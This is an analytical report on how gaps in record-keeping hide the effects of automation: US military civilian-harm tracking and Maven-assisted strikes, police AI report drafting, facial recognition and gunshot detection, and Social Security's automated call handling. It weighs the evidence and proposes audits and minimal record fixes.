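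In 2025 the army stated that it bases its counts on bomb damage assessment. This seems to contradict the officers, but the term covers several kinds of evidence, and in its narrow sense it includes an aerial photograph of a collapsed roof. An army could count militants killed from such photographs by assuming that each suspect was inside, without identifying any bodies. The army may also have resumed fuller checks after the first months of the war.

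Someone with access to the files could settle the question by drawing a random sample of strikes on junior suspects from October and November 2023 and checking each file for a record of who died. The public evidence consists of the officers' accounts, which are consistent with the Times investigation, and a general army statement that doesn't address the period or the type of target in dispute. This evidence favours the officers' account of the first weeks, but there is little evidence about later periods.

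### The American plan for recording civilian harm

The Israeli army reportedly stopped a check it had carried out for years. Much of what the United States lost was new, and some of it had never worked.

In August 2022 the US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, with a deadline of September 2025. It placed specialists in the commands that run US military operations and required these commands to set up cells to assess reports of civilian deaths. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would train staff and do research. A shared database would hold records of investigations, assessments and condolence payments from across the military.

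Congress had already required the department to have a policy on civilian casualties, with uniform standards for recording them and a way for the public to submit allegations. A later law required the department to run the center.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, evaluated the plan in a May 2026 report. The department had mostly met six or seven of the 11 objectives by February 2025 (the evaluation gives both numbers), but it had fully met none by the deadline. Some of the delay had ordinary causes, as 14 parts of the department had trouble hiring and the steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024, three months into the final year.

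Then, in February 2025, the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth eliminate or drastically shrink the center. The Army also wanted to scrap the plan and the policy. As of April 2026 Hegseth had announced no decision, but much of the department had acted as if he had. An official at one command said it had largely given up its staff and duties in this area by March 2025. Another said the command didn't want to spend money on a programme that might soon change.

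Journalists have since reported how many people left. The figures below for the center come from its unreleased annual report, as quoted in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Those for the whole programme come from current and former officials who spoke to ProPublica for *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The figures for Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, come from both outlets, and the rest come from the inspector general.

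| | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | Seven meetings from December 2022 to December 2024 | No further meeting as of September 2025 |
| Shared database | In development, due on 1 October 2025 | The Army stopped paying for it, and it did not arrive |
| Center of Excellence | 40 staff in January 2025 | 9 at the end of 2025 |
| Central Command's civilian harm team | 10 staff (The Intercept) or 16 (ProPublica) | 1 |
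| Whole programme | Slightly under 200 staff | About two dozen, some part-time |

The two starting figures for Central Command may count different groups, but both outlets report that one person remained. The command had said it needed at least nine.

The database was unfinished, although The Intercept describes it as one that the military used to track civilian harm. In the main finding, the inspector general described it as on track for first use in October 2025, but according to an appendix, users who tested it found it unusable. Cancelling the project therefore ended the department's prospect of a searchable record of civilian harm but did not delete an existing one. The staff cuts were a more immediate loss, because those staff received allegations and looked into them.

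After the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, the British monitoring group Airwars tried to send its documentation of civilian casualties to US Southern Command, which covers Latin America. The command had no mechanism for receiving it, and the Pentagon told Airwars to send the material to the center, which was down to nine people by then. It isn't clear that Southern Command ever had such a mechanism. Until recently it rarely carried out strikes, and its instructions on civilian harm were still a draft in early 2025. Under the before-and-after check, this case belongs with the records that nobody had yet started to make, although the law already required the department to provide a way to submit allegations.

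The inspector general had trouble finding out how far the plan had got. The department kept an online tracker in which each office reported its own progress. Policy officials refused to let the evaluators open it, and one official said it was incomplete and inaccurate. They also turned down a request to observe a steering committee meeting. The tracker would have shown which commands said they could collect casualty data, though it contained no such data itself.

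### What the Pentagon disputes

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied to the inspector general in December 2025 that the department was complying with both laws because it had named a senior official responsible for civilian casualty policy and the center still had full-time staff. He said the department therefore needed no compliance plan, but would review the center and the policy to make sure they reflected "current leadership's priorities and direction".

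The inspector general answered that naming an official is only the first thing the law requires. The official must also oversee uniform standards for recording casualties and investigating allegations. The other law gives the center specific tasks. The inspector general has the better argument, because a law that lists duties would have little point if an appointment alone satisfied it.

The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, objected more broadly. It maintained that the steering committee had tracked progress properly and that its own staff had verified what the commands reported. It also said that nobody had used a tool by the name the inspector general gave. It disagreed with the inspector general over the law, maintaining that the department still met its legal requirements. However, its suggested wording for the summary of the findings kept the statements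 that the department had stopped funding the database, stopped holding committee meetings and lost much of its specialist staff.

Explanations for the cuts vary. The center's annual report attributes the end of the database to a department-wide realignment of priorities and resources. The Army's leadership called the programme redundant. Officials told ProPublica that Hegseth regarded the focus on protecting civilians as "woke" and out of step with "maximum lethality". None of these explanations mentions automation. According to Airwars, Hegseth told Congress in May 2026 that no country takes more measures than the United States to minimise civilian casualties.

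Commanders had given military reasons for keeping the programme. When Hegseth polled them in early 2025, nine chose the least severe of three options, a staff cut of 65%, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned that cuts would raise the risk of hitting the wrong target.

The department may now restore part of what it cut. In April 2026, four months after telling the inspector general that no plan was necessary, Colby proposed to Hegseth that the programme restart with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size. The regional commands would get their civilian harm teams back, and the center would move from the Army, which wanted to close it, to the Joint Staff. According to Colby's memo, the staff's work would include investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. ProPublica reported in August that the same commanders supported the proposal. The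 Pentagon does not appear to have announced a decision since. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States sent no delegation to a September meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians in war, part of an effort that the country had co-founded.

Congress also provided $11.6 million for the programme for 2026, although the Pentagon had asked to cut the programme, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, an analysis by a staff member of the Center for Civilians in Conflict. In 2024 the Pentagon had estimated that the programme needed $72.8 million. The analyst could not establish whether the Pentagon had spent the $11.6 million as intended, and found no dedicated funding in its 2027 budget request.

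### What the official count still contains

After the cuts, the Department of War still counted 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in its report to Congress for 2025. For 2024 it had counted two killed and two injured, according to Singh and Ali (2026) of Reuters. All 153 deaths occurred in Yemen, where the United States bombed the Houthi movement for 52 days in the spring of 2025.

Independent groups counted more civilian deaths than the Pentagon did. Researchers at Costs of War, drawing on site visits by the Yemeni organisation Mwatana, counted 208 people killed and 341 injured in the same campaign. Airwars recorded reports of at least 224 deaths. The Pentagon's figure is 74% of the Costs of War death count and 68% of the Airwars count. These percentages are only rough estimates of the share of civilian deaths the Pentagon recorded, because the independent groups may have missed deaths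 or included some fighters.

Two attacks account for 148 of the 153 official deaths, leaving five for all the campaign's other strikes combined. According to Human Rights Watch's *US military claims legal compliance amid unlawful killings* (2026), the Pentagon's report attributes 80 deaths to the attack on the port of Ras Issa and 68 to the attack on a migrant detention center in Saada.

The other strikes may have killed almost nobody, or the military may have missed the deaths they caused. Strikes that kill dozens of people at a port or a detention center attract journalists and aid agencies, and the military then has to respond. A strike that kills two people in a village may go unrecorded unless someone in the command looks into it. We can't work out how many such deaths the Pentagon missed by subtracting its total from an independent one, because the two counts may also differ on Ras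 Issa and Saada. We would need to compare the counts strike by strike. Another 18 incidents were still under investigation when the report came out.

### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The Pentagon was expanding the software that helps find targets while it was losing the staff who assess civilian harm. Project Maven uses computer vision to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in satellite images, video and radar. Commanders typically use it through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which also incorporates Anthropic's language model Claude. All US military services and commands now have access. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) cites Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the agency that runs Maven, who said in 2025 that the number of users had more than quadrupled since early 2024. According to Whitworth, the system could make 1,000 targeting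 decisions an hour, and a team of 20 using it had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in late February 2026, and the US military used Maven in its targeting. According to Responsible Statecraft, Airwars director Emily Tripp said that US forces hit 13,000 targets in 40 days, ten times as many as in Yemen. That is about 325 targets a day, compared with roughly 25 a day in Yemen. The share of these strikes that Maven assisted does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase the software made possible.

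At this pace, recording what happened after the strikes would have required far more people. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, told senators in May that the command had one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. It concerned a school in Minab, where a US strike on the first day of the war killed more than 150 people, most of them children. By then Airwars had documented more than 300 incidents of civilian harm in Iran. One person assessing one incident a week would need almost six years to assess them all.

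When a senator asked about public reports that 22 schools and several hospitals had been hit, Cooper replied, "There's no way we can corroborate that." Corroborating a report means comparing its time and place with the military's own strike log, and then examining images or fragments of the weapon. Central Command had a strike log but lacked people to make the comparison. The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) connects Cooper's answer to the cancelled database, but the connection is fairly weak, because a database only stores reports of harm and makes them easier to search.

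Events a few days later support this reading. Cooper told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend going through the reports, and that only the Minab strike matched a US attack and US munitions. So the command could check reports when senators pressed it to, but it may not have checked them well. The public reports concerned nearly 40 strikes on schools and hospitals, and a weekend seems too short to investigate that many properly. Just Security points out that the result contradicts what independent monitors had found.

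Part of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of linking a death to the force that caused it. Two air forces were bombing the same country, and a family in a collapsed house can rarely tell whose bomb hit it. If the US command finds no matching strike in its log, the strike may have been Israeli, or the log may record a US strike at a slightly different place or time. Each military can truthfully say that it has no record connecting the death to its operations, and neither official count then includes it.

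The rate of civilian deaths per strike also depends on what is counted as a strike. Cooper's 13,629 is a number of munitions, though some reports repeat it as a number of strikes, while Tripp counts targets. One target can be hit with several munitions, so dividing deaths by munitions would give a different rate than dividing by targets.

The military also uses AI to protect civilians. The center's annual report describes an assistant that analyses data on the people and buildings around a possible target. In an Army training exercise, it cut the time needed to assess the civilian surroundings by 97%. The center also used Maven to build a fuller picture of where civilians are, which one defense official called a better layer of protection. These tools use information available before a strike. They might well prevent deaths, but they don't identify who died, and nobody can test their predictions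 in war without the assessments made after strikes.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three people at a US base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. His brother Anmar, a nurse at the local hospital, identified the remains and told Airwars that the family took two days to gather them all.

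Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," Moore said. It was the first time the US military had publicly connected AI with particular strikes.

The US military investigated and accepted that it had killed a civilian. In January 2025 it sent al-Rawi's elder brother a letter of condolence that did not explain the circumstances of the strike. In the summer of 2025 it published a review that acknowledged one civilian casualty from that night, without drawing attention to it. The family says the military paid them no compensation.

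Airwars and The Independent identified al-Rawi as the casualty and connected the two public statements. If AI had helped choose the targets, and the military accepted that one of the strikes had killed al-Rawi, this appeared to be the first time any military had acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. They asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error.

A spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had taken place and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

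The first statement suggests that AI played no part, while the second leaves open whether it did. They are compatible if "no indication" means only that the investigation file doesn't mention AI. But a file with no place to record the use of AI would not mention it even if Maven had found the car. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and says they examine whether civilians were hurt but not what technology selected the target. The inspector general's evaluation also found that the Joint Staff had set no minimum standard for these assessments, such as a list of questions each must answer.

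The military had most of the information needed to detect a harm in this case. It had the outcome, since it knew that al-Rawi had died and which strike had killed him. It also had a denominator, the 85 or more targets of that night, and a general statement that software had helped to choose them. But Central Command could not produce a use record for the strike that could be linked to the casualty file, showing whether Maven had flagged the car and what an analyst had made of it.

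Central Command's reply is consistent with two possibilities. Maven may have kept a log of everything it flagged that night, which an investigator with access could still search by time and coordinates. Or the log may never have existed or may have been kept only for a while, in which case the question can no longer be answered. An auditor should therefore ask for Maven's log before asking for a conclusion.

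Airwars was right to put a question mark in its headline, because Moore's remark covered the night as a whole and does not establish that Maven found the car al-Rawi was standing beside. There is also no evidence that a software mistake caused the death. Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain like that of western Iraq, according to Airwars, but the strike may have hit its intended target with al-Rawi standing too close. Without the use record, an analyst cannot tell which happened, or compare AI-assisted strikes with others. To learn whether Maven makes strikes safer or more dangerous for civilians, an analyst would have to sort a large number of strikes by whether Maven was used and count the civilian deaths in each group.

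The before-and-after check gives an unusual result here, because nothing in the published account suggests that Central Command ever recorded whether software helped pick a target and then stopped. No one needed that record when people alone picked targets. Maven made it necessary, but the form for investigating civilian deaths did not change to include it.

Adding a record of AI use would probably be easy. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. If targeting staff copied that label into each strike's file, and investigators copied the strike's number into the file of each death, a spokesperson could look up whether a fatal strike had used intelligence made with AI.

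## Police records of AI use and of what followed

Some American police forces already label reports drafted with AI. In Palm Beach County, Florida, deputies who let software draft a report must say so at the bottom, so the sheriff's office can find those reports with a keyword search. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such rule, and when someone requested their AI-drafted reports, they replied that they couldn't list them.

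The gaps in police records differ by tool. Forces that use software to draft reports have mostly not kept the software's drafts. With facial recognition, many forces recorded both the search and the arrest, but nothing in the case file connected the two. Forces with gunshot detectors log the time of every alert to the second, but often never establish whether anyone fired a gun.

### How Draft One turns a recording into a report

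Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police, sells a program called Draft One that writes the narrative part of a police report. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The officer stops recording. The camera uploads the audio and other software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft.
2. The officer picks one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest.
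3. Draft One suggests details that the transcript seems to lack. The officer can type or dictate them, or skip this step.
4. Draft One writes a narrative of roughly 200 to 800 words and leaves bracketed gaps where it lacks information.
5. The officer inserts the draft, fills the gaps, edits the text and signs a statement that it matches what the officer remembers.
6. The officer copies the text into the force's own records system or, if the force uses Axon's, submits it there.

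The program works from the words on the recording and does not use the video. If a finished report mentions a threatening gesture, the officer may have added it from memory, or the program may have inferred it from what people said.

When a police force uses Axon's AI to draft reports but stores them in another company's system, the draft exists only in a browser tab, and closing the tab erases it. Axon's own records system kept the final report but not the AI's original draft. Until Axon built a way to save drafts, which it announced for December 2025, nobody could later compare the AI's draft with the report the officer signed.

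One known error shows what such a comparison might catch. Techdirt recounts that a sergeant in Heber City, Utah, told a television station that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and written that an officer had turned into a frog. Anyone would notice that error, but a reader of the finished report would have much more trouble noticing if a suspect had said "yeah" only to show he was listening and the software had written it up as agreement.

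### What the public records showed

In spring 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, sent records requests to dozens of agencies that it believed were using Draft One, and it published the results that July. Palm Beach County and Lake Havasu City, Arizona, which both required a disclosure line, could find their Draft One reports, but Lafayette could not. Palm Beach County found more than 3,000 from about four months.

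A police sergeant in Frederick, Colorado, told Axon that the force could identify AI-drafted reports while the automatic disclosure was on, but not after the force turned it off, according to EFF's guide to requesting these records. The force used the same software before and after the change, so it lost the ability to find these reports because of its own decision about a setting, not because of the automation itself.

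Axon, the developer, had a list of AI-drafted reports that the Frederick police didn't know how to produce themselves. When a Politico reporter asked the force for these reports in 2024, an Axon representative first said that staff would have to go through each user's audit trail. The representative then said that Axon tracked the reports internally, and sent the force an export.

EFF concluded that Axon seemed to have designed Draft One to avoid audits. Its best evidence is a recorded panel discussion in which an Axon product manager said the company deliberately did not store the original draft, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices. This shows that sparing customers legal disclosure was a reason for not keeping drafts, but not that Axon wanted to hide errors. A prosecutor's office that must hand over every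 version of every report has more work even if the versions contain nothing embarrassing.

### What an auditor can learn from Axon's log

*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (Belanger, 2025), published by Ars Technica, reports Axon's reply. The company said that an unalterable audit trail had recorded every use of Draft One from the start, that each police report carries a disclaimer by default, and that agencies could now export counts of the drafts each user had generated and submitted. It also said that it had modelled Draft One on the existing police practice of saving only the final, approved report.

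The export answers one of EFF's complaints. EFF had found no way to list all the officers who used the program, and feared that an evaluator would have to open hundreds or thousands of individual logs. The 2026 guide describes a report that covers all users at once. The remaining limits concern what the log contains:

| Question | Answer from the log |
|---|---|
| Who asked for a draft, when, and from which recording? | Yes |
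| Did the officer change the incident type after the software refused a request? | Yes, because each request carries the type entered |
| Did the officer dictate or type extra details? | Yes, but the log omits the details |
| Did the officer sign the statement? | Yes, with its full wording |
| Did the draft end up in the final report? | Not always |
| What did the software write? | No |
| Did the officer find and correct its mistakes? | No |

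By default, Draft One does not write reports about felonies or arrests, though a police force can change this setting. If the software blocks a report, the officer can enter a lesser charge and try again. A supervisor who reads the log can see both attempts.

The fifth question has no firm answer because officers can discard a draft, or use part of it without signing. According to the guide, they can copy 250 characters at a time, up to half the draft, before the statement appears. Counting requests will therefore overstate the number of reports with AI-written text, and counting signatures may understate it.

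Axon's guide also doesn't support its statement that an officer must edit every report. A force can require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words, but it can also make this a recommendation or leave it off. Moving words around counts as a change. Another optional setting inserts absurd sentences into the draft, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. Deleting them shows that the officer at least skimmed the text, but not that the officer compared it with the recording.

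Axon's comparison with ordinary report-writing is partly right. Police forces did not keep officers' rough drafts before, so Draft One did not end an existing archive. But readers of a signed report used to know that an officer had written it. Now a company's software may have written part of it, and readers need the original draft to know which part. As with Maven, automation created the need for a new record. EFF worries that an officer caught in a false statement could blame the software. The missing draft would equally hurt an honest officer, who could not show that the software had made the mistake.

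Without access to the drafts, researchers have studied things they could measure, such as time. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, used time stamps to compare officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, who had Draft One with officers who didn't. The software saved no time because officers had to remove irrelevant material, fix inaccuracies and add facts it had missed. Most of the officers who used it still believed it was faster, according to Techdirt. If officers can misjudge how long their own work took, their impression that the drafts are accurate is also weak evidence. Manchester stopped using the program in 2024.

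### California keeps the first draft and Utah requires a disclosure

California's SB 524, codified as *Penal Code section 13663*, took effect on 1 January 2026. A police report written wholly or partly with AI must now include the program's name, a disclosure that AI helped write it, and the officer's signature confirming that the facts are correct. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on.

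One earlier version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) would have required police to keep every draft, and another would have required the audit trail to name anyone who changed the report. An auditor who has only the first draft and the final report can see everything that people changed, but not whether the officer or a supervisor changed it.

Utah's older law requires less. Since May 2025, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has required a disclaimer on AI-written reports, a certification that the author checked them, and a policy on generative AI at every agency. It has no rule on keeping drafts. The disclaimer should let a Utah force find its AI-written reports, as Palm Beach County did, but those reports don't show what the officer corrected.

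EFF had predicted that California's rule would make Draft One, as then designed, unlawful in the state. Axon has since changed the design, so the earlier loss of drafts was not technically necessary. The 2026 guide describes a setting, added in response to new legislation, that saves original drafts, and a report that lets agencies download them.

The setting that saves drafts is off by default, which Axon says avoids storing them before a force has updated its retention rules. A force outside California therefore keeps no drafts unless someone turns the setting on, and a California force that overlooks it breaks the law. Forces can also have drafts deleted together with the footage. This would be unlawful in California if the report is kept longer than the footage, and Axon advises forces that must keep reports longer not to use the option. When staff redact a narrative while partly sealing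 a case, the software deletes the whole draft unless they have saved a copy.

Even a police force that saves every draft will not always know whether a detail came from the officer or the AI. If an officer types "he reached for his waistband" into the notes, Draft One includes the detail in the draft, which is saved, but the notes are gone. California's definition treats a first draft as the work of AI alone, so a reader may attribute the officer's claim to the software. An auditor can avoid this problem by starting with drafts for which the log shows no added notes, and can check the others against the recording.

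The law covers programs that draft reports from camera footage or from an officer's dictation. It does not seem to cover an officer pasting typed notes into an ordinary chatbot, and Axon's log does not record that use either.

There is less evidence on what police forces have done than on what Axon has done. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department notified staff of the requirements in *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, but the notice isn't evidence that deputies follow them. No public audit appears to have tested whether California's forces have the drafts. An auditor could quickly test compliance by drawing 50 reports that carry the disclosure and asking for the first draft of each. The auditor could then draw 50 signed statements from Axon's log and look for the disclosure in the matching reports. This second check matters because officers can delete an automatic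 footer before they submit the text. The public can't easily run either check because California exempts police narratives from public disclosure.

Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a plan to compare Draft One's drafts with finished reports so that the software can learn each agency's preferred style. Axon's software will extract the changes from each pair, keep only rules that appear in more than 60% of an agency's pairs, and delete the working copies within six hours. The filter protects privacy and suits the goal of learning style, but it would also remove almost every factual correction, since officers don't correct the same wrong name in most of their reports. An agency that wanted an error rate could run the same comparison and keep the rare changes instead.

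The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have extended the state's law by requiring police forces to publish which safeguards their software offers and whether officers can switch them off. The Senate passed the bill 28–0, but the House returned it in March without passing it, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

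Prosecutors can act without a new law because they decide what they will accept from the police. Those in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse narratives that AI helped to write. Prosecutors elsewhere have been milder. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) reports that a small but growing number of Michigan departments use such software and that the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies in November 2026 about disclosing AI in written narratives.

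### Facial recognition searches that never reached the case file

When detectives have a photograph of an unknown suspect, facial recognition software can compare it with millions of mugshots or driving-licence photos and return a list of similar faces. Police usually call the result a lead, which they must confirm by other means. The software or the analyst's log often records the search, and a police report records the arrest. To find out how often searches lead to wrongful arrests, somebody has to match the search records to the arrest reports.

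In October 2024 the Washington Post reported on records from police departments in 15 states, covering more than 1,000 investigations that had used facial recognition. Officers routinely failed to tell defendants that they had used the software. In their reports they often wrote that they had identified the suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer. The police in Coral Springs, Florida, told officers not to mention the software in written reports. A senior officer there said that Florida exempts investigative techniques from public disclosure, and that the department would reveal the source of a lead if asked in a criminal case, though a defendant who doesn't know about the search is unlikely to ask.

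Courts can order disclosure once a defendant knows that police used AI. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga was entitled to information, including error rates, about the facial recognition software that had helped police identify him. He could request it because the search had come up in his case.

By January 2025 the Post had counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. The ways in which the software's part became known were fairly haphazard:

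| Person and arrest | How the match came to light |
|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | During questioning, a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong |
| Randal Reid, Georgia, on a Louisiana warrant, 2022 | The warrant application cited a "credible source", which lawyers and reporters traced to facial recognition |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant when police arrested her for a carjacking, and she sued |

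Williams might never have learned why he was arrested if the detective had said nothing. Reid spent almost a week in jail over thefts in a state he said he had never visited.

### Why eight known cases do not give an error rate

These eight confirmed wrongful arrests do not show whether the software fails rarely or often, even when compared with the many thousands of searches that police have run, because both the total number of wrongful arrests and the number of arrests that began with a match are unknown.

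Invented figures show how wide the range is. If eight known cases are between 1% and 80% of all wrongful arrests, the total is between 10 and 800. If police made between 2,000 and 50,000 arrests after a match, the share that were wrongful could be anywhere from 0.02% to 40%.

The eight known cases are also an unusual sample. Prosecutors dropped the charges in all of them. The accused had alibis, tattoos that didn't match or bodies that plainly differed from the one on the video, and they had someone to argue their case. The list would not include an innocent person who pleaded guilty to get out of jail, or one whose charges were dropped without anyone mentioning a search. Detroit accounts for several of the cases, perhaps because its software was worse, its detectives were more careless, or lawyers and reporters knew to look there after the first case.

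To calculate a rate, an auditor has to start with the searches rather than the complaints. Detroit agreed to a similar approach in 2024, when it settled with Williams. The settlement required an audit of cases since 2017 in which police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. An auditor can follow each of those cases to its end, count how many failed and why, and divide by the total to get a rate. This would miss some errors, because a conviction doesn't prove that the police had the right person.

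London's Metropolitan Police publishes an estimate of how many faces its live facial recognition scans, which provides a denominator for calculating the rate of false alerts. Officers park a van with cameras in a busy street, and software compares passing faces with a watchlist. For each deployment, the force also publishes the size of the watchlist and the number of alerts, false alerts and arrests. In the year to September 2025, it reported more than 3 million faces scanned, 2,077 alerts, ten false alerts and 962 arrests.

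The ten false alerts amount to about 3 per million faces, the figure the force prefers to stress, or about one in 200 alerts. The rate per face is relevant to someone deciding whether to walk down the street, and the rate per alert to an officer deciding how to treat a person the software has picked out. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. With so few cases, chance could explain a good part of this, but a force that recorded only arrests would not have noticed the pattern.

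The Met can count false alerts because officers normally check within minutes who the person is. It can't count the wanted people who walked past without an alert, and its figures for the vans exclude searches of stored images, the kind that led to the American arrests. The log is therefore useful evidence about false alerts in the street, but little evidence of how accurate police facial recognition is in general.

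### Gunshot alerts without a recorded result

ShotSpotter, sold by a company now called SoundThinking, uses microphones on roofs and lamp posts to detect gunfire. Software estimates where a bang came from and whether it was a gunshot, a reviewer at the company listens to the recording, and police receive an alert. Every alert is recorded with a time and a location, but the record of what happened depends on what officers find in the street and whether they write it down.

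In August 2021, Chicago's Inspector General examined police records of AI alerts and of what followed them. The office matched 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 to which the city had sent police with the recorded results of the police response and with reports of people officers had stopped. It matched them by the event number that dispatchers give each incident.

| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | Number | Share of alerts |
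|---|---|---|
| Alerts with a police response | 50,176 | 100% |
| Recorded result: evidence of a gun crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Recorded result: no such evidence | 37,274 | 74.3% |
| No recorded result | 8,346 | 16.6% |

The widely quoted figure of 9.1% counts every alert without a recorded result as one where officers found nothing. If officers had found evidence at all 8,346 of those alerts, the share would be 25.7%. The gap between the two figures comes from missing records rather than from the microphones. The true share is probably much closer to 9.1%, since officers have more reason to record a result when they find something.

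The stops were harder to trace. Only 1,056 alerts, about 2%, shared an event number with a report of a stop. A search of stop reports for the product's name found another 1,366 stops that might have resulted from alerts but had no matching number. Matching by event number alone could therefore have missed more than half of the possible cases. The Inspector General concluded that the police had not shown the system's value, and that if the results reflected missing or unmatched records, the department's record-keeping was obstructing any real evaluation.

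New York's Comptroller found in June 2024 that police had confirmed shootings after 8% to 20% of alerts in eight sampled months of 2022 and 2023. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings, found 47 to be unfounded, and classed the other 771 as unconfirmed.

An unconfirmed alert may have been a real shot or a false alarm. The gunman may have driven off or used a revolver, which leaves no cartridge cases behind, or the noise may have been a firework. New York's records from that month are consistent with anywhere from 13% of the alerts being right, if all 771 unconfirmed ones were false alarms, to 95%, if all were real shots.

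Critics and SoundThinking have each filled this gap with the assumption that suits them. Critics have counted every alert without evidence as a false alarm. SoundThinking has advertised an accuracy of 97%, based on an analysis it commissioned that relied on police customers to report errors. That method counts an alert as correct if nobody complains, so a police force that recorded nothing would give the system a score of 100%. An officer who finds an empty street also has little reason to complain to the company.

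A city could narrow the range by sending a team back in daylight to the sites of a random sample of unconfirmed alerts, to look for cartridge cases and ask for doorbell video. Test shots at known times and places would show how many real shots the microphones miss. Neither audit would show whether automation made police records worse, because residents also report gunfire that officers can't confirm. Testing that would require comparing how often alerts and residents' calls lack a recorded result, and how many findings each produces per visit, as with predictive patrols.

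Chicago switched the system off in September 2024, after Mayor Brandon Johnson declined to keep it. New York's Comptroller had advised the police not to renew their contract without a fuller evaluation, but they renewed it that December. Both cities had similarly incomplete results, and neither could have determined from its own records whether to keep the system.

### The smallest repair for each tool

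Each tool needs a different repair, and none requires the police to change how they use it:

| Tool | Missing record | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|
| Draft One | The half of the use record that contains what the software wrote | Turn on the setting that saves first drafts, and save the officer's notes with them |
| Facial recognition | The link between search and arrest | Put the search number in the arrest report and the warrant application, and give both to the defence |
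| Gunshot detection | The outcome | Don't let officers close an alert without entering a result, with separate codes for "searched, found nothing" and "did not search" |

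## Welfare records of calls, debts and refused benefits

Chicago police left the result blank after one gunshot alert in six. Welfare agencies leave fewer blanks because almost every case ends in an event their systems can count, such as a call handled or a debt raised. But these entries record what the agency did. The agency often finds out whether its answer on the phone was right, or whether the person owed the money, only if that person complains or appeals.

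### Social Security callers whom the survey leaves out

Social Security's telephone survey skips callers served only by software, and the December 2025 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General contains enough figures to estimate what share of callers that is:

- In fiscal 2024, software handled about 300,000 calls a month, or 3.6 million in the year. The agency served 68 million callers in fiscal 2025, 65% more than the year before, so it served about 41 million in 2024. The survey therefore left out about 9%.
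- In fiscal 2025, software served 34.7 million of 67.8 million callers, so the survey left out 51%.

Both percentages are doubtful because the 2024 data are unaudited and the agency overcounted automated calls until April 2025. For example, it counted a caller twice if they asked about a replacement card and then about a local office. The agency also changed its telephone platform in August 2024.

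A table that the Social Security Administration sent to Senator Susan Collins in June 2026 allows a better estimate. For October 2024 to April 2025, its total of callers served matches the sum of the audit's monthly figures exactly, so the two documents seem to use the same data. Subtracting the table's figures from the audit's annual totals gives the five months after the agency corrected its counting:

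| Period | Served by software | Served by employees | Left out of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to April 2024 | 6.7 million | 16.3 million | 29% |
| October 2024 to April 2025 (with the counting error) | 24.7 million | 17.5 million | 59% |
| May to September 2025 (by subtraction) | 10.0 million | 15.6 million | 39% |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | 13.2 million | 22.9 million | 37% |

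The table also casts doubt on the 9% for 2024. If software took only 3.6 million calls that year, employees took about 37.5 million. According to the table, they served 16.3 million callers in the first seven months, so they would have had to serve another 21 million in the last five, nearly twice as many a month. The audit's figure of 300,000 calls a month may cover only some kinds of automated call.

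The survey therefore probably left out about three callers in ten in early 2024 and nearly four in ten in early 2026. That is a much smaller increase than from 9% to 51%, although the number of callers left out still almost doubled. Employees also served 40% more callers in the second period, so more people could take the survey.

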